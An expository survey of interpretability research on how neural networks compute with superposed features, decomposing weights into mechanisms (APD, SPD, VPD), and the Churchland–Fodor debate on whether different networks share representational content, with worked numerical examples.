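Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the 2023 study, describes features as better units of analysis than neurons and as a way to break networks down "into parts we can understand". In the study itself, Bricken and colleagues are more cautious and take no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. But they think that finding similar features in two models with different random starts supports the first view.

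The first premise is sound, and tensor products show how it can be true. The one-layer model, where the median neuron scored zero, supports the second well. But Arora and colleagues found that neurons in larger models give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, so the contrast between neurons and features may be smaller than the early ratings suggested. The third premise is true of the stable features that pass tests at natural values, but unproven for most of the millions of others.

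The evidence supports the conclusion that some directions, and some regions spanned by several directions, are better candidates for parts than single neurons are. It doesn't establish that they are the right parts. If two dictionaries divide the same plane differently and work equally well, there is no reason to prefer either set of directions as the right parts.

These methods do not divide up the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder uses only the activations those weights produce. A transcoder comes closer because it reproduces what a block computes, but it does so with its own weights, which may divide the computation differently.

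## Computing with features that share neurons

A list of features does not show how a network calculates new features from old ones. Suppose a layer receives an activation vector in which thousands of features overlap, and must produce a feature that is on only when a text is both in French and about cooking. The layer could first separate the features, so that *French* and *cooking* each have a neuron, and then combine the two. Or its neurons could work directly on the overlapping features, with each neuron contributing to many such combinations. Researchers call the second method computation in superposition. It would let a layer calculate more functions than it has neurons, but single neurons would then be a poor choice of unit for dividing the network into parts.

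### Twenty-one ANDs from seven neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that calculates the AND of every pair of its input features. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the AND of two features is 1 only if both are on. One neuron can calculate it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair of n features would require n(n − 1)/2 neurons. Their layer instead shares neurons among pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are on. The readout for a pair averages all the neurons that receive both features.

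Here is a small version with hand-picked subsets. It has seven features, which form 21 pairs, and only seven neurons.

| Neuron | Features it receives |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| E | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| F | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| G | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each neuron covers six pairs of features, and two neurons cover each pair. Features 1 and 2 both feed into neurons A and B, so the readout for their AND is (A + B)/2.

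| Features that are on | A | B | Readout for 1 AND 2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have only features 1 and 2 in common, so no other pair can activate both. Every other pair of features also has two neurons that only that pair can activate together. When at most two features are on, a wrong reading never exceeds 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer for all 21 ANDs. With three features on, as in the last row, the method can fail.

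Averaging over more neurons reduces the error. With eight features and 14 neurons that each receive four of them, every pair of features can share three neurons, with every other feature going to exactly one of those three. If feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off, each further active feature adds only 1/3 to the reading for their AND. All 28 ANDs are now correct with up to three features on.

The random design works the same way at larger scale. In a layer of d neurons, Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron with probability log²n/√d. Any third feature therefore connects to only about that fraction of a pair's neurons, and the fraction shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸n/ε² keeps every error below ε. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so for large enough n this width is far smaller than one neuron per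 pair would require. The formula is of little use for practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸n is already about 25 billion for a million features, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair.

The design also works when the input features are superposed. The network's weights are then the product of two matrices, one that reads the features out of the activation vector and one that connects them to the neurons. Because the network uses only this product, no neuron represents a single feature. The required width rises to about √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

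Small errors become a problem over many layers because each layer passes its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a correction layer after each computing layer to reduce the interference before the next calculation. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the approach from single ANDs to many small networks packed into a large one, and finds that how many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their total number of neurons. Its error calculation for several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a revised construction.

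### Storing features and computing them

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. Each task in the paper's main family is to compute an ordered list of m ANDs, each of two input features. The network's design is fixed, and only its parameters change from task to task.

Two different tasks need different parameters, or the network would give the same answers to both. The number of tasks therefore sets a minimum number of bits for the parameters. With seven input features, for example, the 21 possible ANDs can be listed in 21! orders, about 5 × 10¹⁹. Each order is a different task, and giving each its own fixed-length code takes 66 bits. In general, the parameters need on the order of m log m bits for m ANDs. A matrix that connects d neurons to d others has d² weights, so with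 a fixed number of such matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, d must be at least of order √(m log m).

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. The last column of the table ignores constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms, so it only indicates scale.

| What the layer or network must do | Order of width for m outputs | For a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
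| Store which few outputs are on | log m is enough | 20 |
| Compute any task in the family | √(m log m) is necessary | 4,500 |
| Compute any task in the family | √m log m is enough | 20,000 |
| Compute with one neuron per output | m | 1,000,000 |

The lower bound holds even when at most two input features are on. It also applies to networks that make mistakes, provided they are right on more than half of a specified set of test inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker. The construction handles more active inputs, but its width grows exponentially with their number.

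The bound applies to a network design that can perform every task in the family, and a single task may need much less, so the seven-neuron network is not a counterexample. It always computes the same 21 ANDs, and reordering them would require changing the readout, which the count of seven neurons does not include. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats this kind of readout as a stand-in for later layers that use many of the ANDs.

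### The compressed-computation dispute

None of these proofs shows that training would find such a solution. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a toy network that seemed to have found one. It had 50 neurons and had to calculate ReLU(x) for each of 100 features, few of which were on at any time. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature. The toy network's error was lower, apparently because it spread the computation across its neurons.

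Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented in 2025, traced the advantage to something else. Besides its neurons, the network had a direct route that added a copy of the input to the output. The features lay along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and because these directions overlapped slightly, the copy of each feature contained traces of the others. The neurons could lower the error by correcting for those traces. In effect, their target was

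y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they trained a network with M and then retrained it without M, its error immediately returned to that level. Making M larger reduced the error further, up to a point. They could not fully explain the trained network, but a solution they constructed from M alone also achieved an error below 0.0833. The original result is therefore poor evidence of computation in superposition.

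Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) reached a more positive result in the sequel, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the direct route, so M was zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This change can alter which solution has the lower loss. For example, if one solution has errors of 0 and 0.6 on two features and another has 0.45 on both, the first has the lower sum of squares (0.36 against 0.405), but the second has the lower sum of fourth powers (0.082 against 0.130).

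With squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half of them would have given a loss 28 times as high. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, much as in the AND design. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. The outputs fell somewhat short of their targets, because shrinking them also reduces interference.

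The particular neurons assigned to each feature hardly mattered. The researchers wrote a simplified description of the network that kept its assignments and replaced everything else with three numbers, and its loss was 1.13 times the original. With an artificial assignment that had small overlaps, the loss was 1.12 times the original. The code works because of its overall pattern of sharing, so there may be no interesting reason why a given neuron serves a given feature.

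Even when sharing would work, a network may learn another method. *Computation in Superposition* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognize the names of eight famous athletes. Some of its neurons used a shared code. Others worked in pairs that gave each first name a score and its matching surname the opposite score. *Babe* (+1) and *Ruth* (−1) cancel, but *Peyton* (+2) and *Ruth* (−1) add up to 1, which counts against the name. One such pair can recognize any number of names, as long as no first name or surname occurs twice, so a network can recognize more items than it has neurons without computing in superposition. However, the pair doesn't represent which athlete it is, so later layers couldn't use it to look up the person's sport.

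### Evidence from language models

The evidence is much weaker for language models. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND of features readable by a suitable linear readout. A trained model's activations may therefore contain a readable AND that no later layer uses, so finding one is not enough to show that the model computes with it.

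In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the more specific prediction that a model computing in superposition over several layers must remove interference while preserving real features. They turned an activation vector near the start of a model towards a chosen direction and measured how far it had to turn before the activations near the end changed by a set amount. Small turns had little effect, which is expected if later layers remove noise. If those layers also distinguish features from noise, they should resist a mixture of two feature directions more than either direction alone.

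Let x and y be the two components of a mixture, each as a fraction of the amount that would be enough alone. The set change then occurs where

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an even mixture needs the same total size as a single direction, so single directions have no special status in the model. If p is 2.3, the mixture has to be about 5 percent larger, and if p is 3, about 12 percent. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that separate pairs of prompts such as "he" and "she" sentences, 2.28 for the most active features of a sparse autoencoder, and 2.03 for random directions. The result for prompt pairs held in five other models.

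These effects are small, though imprecise directions may be partly to blame. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. A larger problem is that a model could correct errors in stored features even if it used separate neurons for each calculation. The researchers also note that later layers may pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. In their preliminary experiments, some directions with a high p did not otherwise behave like features. The results are consistent with computation in superposition, but they don't identify any function that a language model calculates this way.

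### Operations and noise

In the seven-neuron network, neuron A is active whenever at least two of features 1, 2, 4 and 7 are on. Its activity can help establish any of six ANDs, depending on the other neurons. Silencing A pushes the readings for those six ANDs below the threshold and leaves the other fifteen intact. An experimenter who tested only 1 AND 2 might wrongly conclude that A was the detector for that pair.

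The network is much simpler to describe when divided into ANDs instead of neurons. With at most two features on, each thresholded output depends only on its own two features, and the stray readings of 0.5 have no effect. Divided this way, the network is a component system, even though every neuron is shared. But with features 1, 4 and 5 on, stray readings add up and change the answer for 1 AND 2. If this happens rarely and only causes mistakes, it is reasonable to call it noise. The network would be integrated if such interactions were common and helped to determine what each operation contributed.

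To measure this in a trained model, researchers need to know the connections between its features. In a transcoder, the direct connection between two features depends on how much their directions overlap, and in a crowded space nearly all directions overlap a little. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that do not help the model. They suggest that being able to explain a whole model, and not just its behaviour on one input at a time, may depend on being able to ignore these weights.

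Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.)

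Most of the possible interactions in this small model are therefore close to noise. But the remaining 15 percent amount to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of original parameters, and no clear gap separates effective connections from ineffective ones. Some harmful connections have effects as large as those of many helpful ones. A single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its contribution depends on context even though its strength is fixed. This dependence is compatible with a component system whose parts follow fixed rules. The pruning results don't show how often one feature changes what another does.

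Separate operations on features may still share weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and both need to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding together a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. Changing the weight for one feature also changes it for the other.

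## Splitting weights into separate mechanisms

A single weight that serves two features can't be divided between them, but a larger set of weights may be the sum of parts that do separate jobs, even if every part uses all the weights. Parameter decomposition methods search for such parts by writing a trained network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, so that any one input needs only a few of them. These methods are the most direct test of the PDP group's claim that no weight or group of weights is reserved for one item.

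### Two mechanisms in one matrix

The linear associator with perpendicular inputs shows what these methods look for. Its weights are the sum of the two associations' shares, which serve here as the components:

| | Weights, by row | Output for (0.6, 0.8) | Output for (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Component 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.4, −1.8) | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) |
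| Whole matrix | (0.4, 2.2) and (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Each input needs only one component, though the two components share all four weights. Each component also has rank one, so it reads from one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output.

This division depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The matrix can also be split by column, into one component with rows (0.4, 0) and (3, 0) and another with rows (0, 2.2) and (0, −1). These components also have rank one, but each input in the table needs both of them. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each would need only one of the column components, but both of the components in the table. A decomposition therefore describes how the weights handle a particular range of inputs.

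### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The paper suggests that if a network uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, a single vector in the space of all its weights implements that mechanism, even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Removing this vector should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

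Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- *Faithfulness* is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- *Minimality* is the difference between the network's output and the output when only the most important components are active.
- *Simplicity* is the sum of σᵖ over the active components, where the σ's are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that make up each matrix and p is less than 1.

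The third loss is lower for components with fewer pieces. If p is 0.5, two pieces of strength 1 add 2 to the loss, while one piece of strength √2, which has the same total squared weight, adds about 1.19. Without this loss, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two perfectly.

To measure exactly how important each component is for an input, APD would have to run the network with every combination of components removed. Instead, it estimates the effect of removing a component from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each weight. The estimate is exact for a linear layer but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose one component supplies all of a sigmoid unit's net input of 10. The gradient there is nearly zero, so APD would estimate that removing the component changes the unit's output by about 0.0005, when removing it would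 actually lower the output from almost 1 to 0.5.

The researcher also has to choose in advance how many components may be active in each batch of inputs. The right number is unknown for a real model, and APD's results are very sensitive to the choice. APD also needs a lot of memory, because every component takes up as much as the network itself.

### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which builds each weight matrix from rank-one subcomponents. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows SPD to separate mechanisms that work on overlapping features.

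For each subcomponent, a very small network learns to predict its importance, g, from how strongly the current activations match the direction it reads. If g is 1, the output needs the subcomponent at full strength. If g is 0, removing any amount of it should make no difference. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.95 therefore keeps at least 95 percent of its strength.

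SPD has four losses. One is the faithfulness loss from APD. Two measure how much the output changes when SPD weakens subcomponents at random, one in all layers together and the other in one layer at a time. The last adds up the importances, each raised to a power. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never test whether the network needs them.

Random weakening is a stricter test than removing everything unimportant at once. Suppose we add two more components to the associator, Q, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and its negative, −Q, so that the four components still sum to the original weights. Removing component 2, Q and −Q together leaves the correct output, (2, 1), for the input (0.6, 0.8), so all three look unimportant. But removing only −Q changes the output to (3, 1).

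This test also rules out a lookup table, in which every training example has its own component that produces the network's answer. Such a table would reproduce the outputs without showing how the network computes them. It fails the test because random weakening would often leave other examples' components partly active, which would make the answer wrong.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

Both teams tested their methods on the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which pass features through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. The correct components of these networks are known because each feature has its own column of weights. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching component, and relative length is that component's length divided by the column's.

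| Network | Alignment, APD | Alignment, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then made the task harder by inserting a matrix that copies the hidden layer unchanged. With five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition has seven subcomponents, five for the features and two for the copy. SPD had 20 available for each matrix and found seven of appreciable size. APD failed on this network. The two copying subcomponents are active on almost every input, and any two perpendicular directions would copy the layer equally well, so the two are meaningful only as a pair.

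A third test used the compressed-computation network, which has 50 neurons for 100 features. In the weights leading into the neurons, both methods found one component per feature, each spread over several shared neurons. Braun and colleagues checked their components by removing half of them at random. The output changed a great deal when they removed the component for the active feature, but barely changed otherwise. However, some components also helped compute a second feature.

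The methods disagreed about the weights leading out of the neurons. APD found about 100 components, one per feature, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so amounted to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because its limit on active components was badly chosen, and SPD's decomposition reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. But they did not know the right answer beforehand. When they increased the penalty on importance, SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per feature, with a worse reconstruction. The number of mechanisms a method finds can depend on how strongly it rewards sparsity.

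### Decomposing a language model

By late 2025, researchers had applied SPD to a toy transformer and to one layer of GPT-2 small. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also describes an alternative called L3D, which looks for sparsely active directions that reconstruct each example's gradient instead of the weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention and feedforward blocks of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds adversarial ablation to SPD's random ablation, searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage a single subcomponent from combining unrelated mechanisms.

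Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, the decomposition used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. When the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the team's transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, so VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects dictionary learning.

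| What is active | Loss when predicting text |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Important subcomponents, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 |
| Important subcomponents only | 2.94 |

The difference between a loss of 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training. Adversarial ablation is a more serious problem. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of subcomponents to ablate, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions). After 320 steps it was 40, so the model depends on some combinations of subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant.

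The team doesn't want complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts. They expect better decompositions could be much more robust than this one, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The apparent size of a mechanism can depend greatly on how strict the test is. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed found six. They form two pathways, one that carries information about gender from "princess" and one that responds to the verb "lost". With only these six active, the probability rises to 0.895. But when an adversary chooses which of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability falls below 0.0005.

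A search that accounted for adversarial ablation kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but the model's own computation involves far more of its weights. Studies that find a small circuit by removing everything else at once may likewise underestimate how many weights the model uses.

### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that activations are needed to choose among the many possible decompositions of a matrix. Their method, ASPD, pairs each rank-one component with a feature from a sparse code of the activations, and the component is active only when its feature is. ASPD is trained to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, whereas VPD mainly checks the model's final output.

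They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model was given four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

In the Qwen model, Cao and colleagues also deleted the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. The resulting changes were 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components. For VPD, the changes were 0.9 times as concentrated, slightly worse than random.

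These results seriously challenge VPD's ability to scale, but they are weaker evidence that the weights themselves are separable. ASPD does not require the components to sum to the original weights, or the network to tolerate the removal of unneeded components in any combination. It can identify understandable operations in a matrix without showing that they account for all of its weights.

Other recent methods define simple components differently or search for fewer of them. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses rank-one components that each combine a sparse column with a sparse row. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) aims to recover selected mechanisms, using a 12-block transformer. A targeted search could take much less computation than a full decomposition, but it could not establish whether the rest of the network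 is separable.

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are mostly zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) removes single weights and examines the texts where the model's predictions change most. Its results suggest that single weights can have recognizable functions in sparse models, but not in ordinary dense ones. The PDP group's view of single weights is therefore fairly accurate for ordinary networks, though training can produce networks that it doesn't fit.

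### Whether the method builds in its answer

Parameter decomposition rewards sparsity, and Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The reward can't by itself create the separation the method reports, because the components must still sum to the real weights, and removing unneeded ones must preserve the output. These methods can also report a single mechanism where a hundred were possible, as SPD did for the output matrix in the compressed-computation network.

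If most inputs needed most of the components at any acceptable level of accuracy, across settings and random starts, that would cast doubt on separable mechanisms. The method could in principle produce this result, but in a language model the same result could also come from a poorly trained decomposition. VPD's weak scores on larger models are ambiguous in this way. A useful control would be to decompose two networks of similar size, one built from separate mechanisms and one built to use all its weights on every input, and check that the method distinguishes them.

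Even a successful decomposition may not be unique. A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that mechanisms that are always active together are especially hard to separate. The SPD team also found that their results for networks with several layers depended on the random initialization.

Mechanisms that span layers are also hard to isolate. An APD component can include weights from every layer, but the simplicity loss may be higher for a computation spread over two layers than for the same computation in one. SPD and VPD find subcomponents within single matrices and have to group them afterwards. SPD's toy models included mechanisms spread over two or three layers, and the researchers grouped the subcomponents using what they already knew about the task. VPD groups subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism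 whose parts act at different positions.

Editing tests the decomposition without relying on its own losses. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, changing its output direction so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but LoRA, trained on 947 examples, achieved this with fewer side effects, even though the team had picked a task that suited their method. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* describes a small hackathon study of the same model, in which fine-tuning worked better when it changed only a single subcomponent associated with German. These results suggest that some components can be used to control the model's behaviour, but only a few of the 10,000 were tested this way.

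### Jobs, contexts and interactions

VPD's best-understood subcomponents have jobs of their own, which is the first test of an integrated system. These subcomponents often don't match the parts an engineer would name. For example, one pair in the second layer directs attention to recent words in several attention heads at once, and removing one member of the pair sharply reduced this attention in all of them. But some subcomponents seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input points along or against their direction, so a rank-one subcomponent isn't always a single mechanism. Most of the reported jobs concern grammar, punctuation and types of word, and they don't yet show that a belief such as "dogs have fur" has a component of its own.

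A subcomponent can consistently respond to much the same inputs while its effect on the output depends on another subcomponent. For example, one subcomponent in the second layer responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the model's output only if a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, because it influences attention only when a matching subcomponent is active on that word. Their function is easier to describe if we treat the two as one part that links such verbs to an earlier "it" or "there".

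A bracket-closing example gives a rough measure of how much two subcomponents interact. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The interaction is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the separate losses. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a better scale for this than probabilities, because the model adds up scores and converts them to probabilities at the end. In log-odds, the losses are 1.86, 1.32 and 3.22, so the interaction is only about 0.03. In probabilities, they are 0.389, 0.304 and 0.501, and the interaction is −0.192.

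The two subcomponents therefore contribute almost independently on this prompt, as one would expect in a component system, even though one partly feeds into the other. A single pair is little evidence about the other 10,000 subcomponents. The damage from adversarial ablation doesn't show whether they interact either, because many small contributions can add up to a large loss without interacting. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect of removing each harmful combination with the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time.

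## Whether different networks represent the same contents

Researchers use dictionary learning and parameter decomposition to look for parts inside one trained network. If a second network has parts with the same contents, those parts are less likely to be accidents of a single training run. But two networks may have different numbers of units and no weights in common, so it isn't obvious what "the same contents" means. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued about this through the 1990s with Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore.

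### Content as a position

Churchland's theory, state-space semantics, identifies a concept with a point or region in a network's activation space, where concepts that lie close together have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention some evidence that fits the theory. People largely agree about which things are similar, for example, and they recognize a word faster just after seeing a related one.

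Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within the same space. Suppose your space for faces and mine both have a face at (0.8, 0.2). If the first dimension represents the width of the nose in your space and the weight of the face's owner in mine, the match doesn't show that we represent the same thing. We would also have to know that our dimensions represent the same properties. But a theory of content should explain what makes two things represent the same property, so the theory seems to assume what it should explain.

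### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions don't have to match. They showed two networks the same inputs, recorded the hidden activation vectors, and measured the distance between every pair of vectors within each network. Then they calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units.

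Suppose network A has two hidden units and responds to a red, an orange and a blue sample with (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). Network B has three hidden units and responds with (0, 0, 0), (6, 3, 6) and (−2, 11, 10). Every distance between samples in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, although the vectors look unrelated. The table adds two more networks. Its last column uses a measure Churchland proposed, which divides the difference between the two networks' distances for each pair of samples by the sum of those distances, averages these fractions, and subtracts the average from 1.

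| Network | Red–orange | Orange–blue | Red–blue | Correlation with A | Churchland's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 15 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| D | 13 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0.44 |

The two measures give different answers about which network is most like A. Scale doesn't affect correlation, so B gets a perfect score. Adding a constant to all the distances doesn't affect it either, so D also gets a perfect score, although its triangle is nearly equilateral and A's has a right angle. Churchland's measure gives B a lower score because of its size unless someone rescales B first.

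Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings used measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity over several units. The fourth used only the sample's number in a list. Because the list was in order of colour, this number carried some information about the correct category. For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

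Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different wavelength encodings had correlations above 0.8 with each other and somewhat lower correlations with the list-number networks. The decimal and bump encodings were themselves almost perfectly correlated, so agreement between networks that use them is not surprising. The binary encoding is a better test because its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6.

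A second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with each other for both encodings tested. Their correlations with the input distances averaged only 0.232 for the wavelength encoding and 0.333 for the list numbers, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the input. But the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time.

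High correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters gave every network the same five labels. Suppose each of two networks squeezes every colour into a single point and arranges the five points independently of the other network. About 80 percent of sample pairs are then of different colours. If the distances between colours vary by 20 percent of their average, the expected correlation is about

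0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.83

even though the networks agree only about which samples have the same colour. The experiments show that networks with different units can group inputs in the same way. They provide less evidence that the networks agree about how the groups relate to each other, which is what Churchland's theory needs.

### Similar geometry and the same content

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that a method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't show that the matched states mean the same thing. Their reason was that the dimensions of a hidden layer are neurons, while the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties such as redness or weight.

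Fodor and Lepore also argue that agreement on some dimensions is not enough to make two concepts similar. Suppose you and I place rocks at the same position for hardness, colour and weight, but you also think that rocks are alive and about as abstract as numbers. Our concepts of a rock match on every dimension we share, yet it seems wrong to call them similar. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to decide how much such extra beliefs should count.

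They object more broadly that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so a theory that gives "Nixon is dead" a meaning only similar to the right one can make the sentence true while Nixon is still alive. Explanations of action have the same problem, since someone who wants a diamond may not want even a close imitation. Things are always similar in some respect, and the explanation depends on which respect.

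In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland replies that the measure compares an abstract pattern, which two systems can share even if all their connections and responses differ, rather than whole brain states. Laakso and Cottrell's method pairs points by the sample that caused them. Churchland instead lays one network's points over the other's, turns them until they fit as closely as possible, and pairs the points that land together. He treats mirror images as equivalent. He grants that a symmetrical arrangement could have two equally good translations, but expects that training will almost never produce such an arrangement.

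In the three-sample example, network C's distances are 4, 3 and 5, so its triangle fits A's exactly when turned over. But the fit pairs C's point for the red sample with A's point for the blue one. Churchland's account commits him to saying that these two points have the same meaning, although red light causes one and blue light the other. He accepts that a concept has no automatic connection to the world. An accidental fit is also much less likely with hundreds of irregularly placed points than with three. Fodor and Lepore, who think that causal connections to the world fix the meanings of basic concepts, would take the example as a refutation.

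Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Calvo Garzón (2003), is that two people's concepts of *grandmother* will get a low similarity score because they know different things about their grandmothers. Laakso and Cottrell's networks avoided this problem because they all learned from the same samples. Language models usually learn from different but overlapping collections of text, so they are a more realistic test.

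### Convergence in large models

*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that philosophers writing about language models should stop ignoring his work. Researchers have nevertheless returned, on a much larger scale, to his question of whether different networks represent the same contents. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

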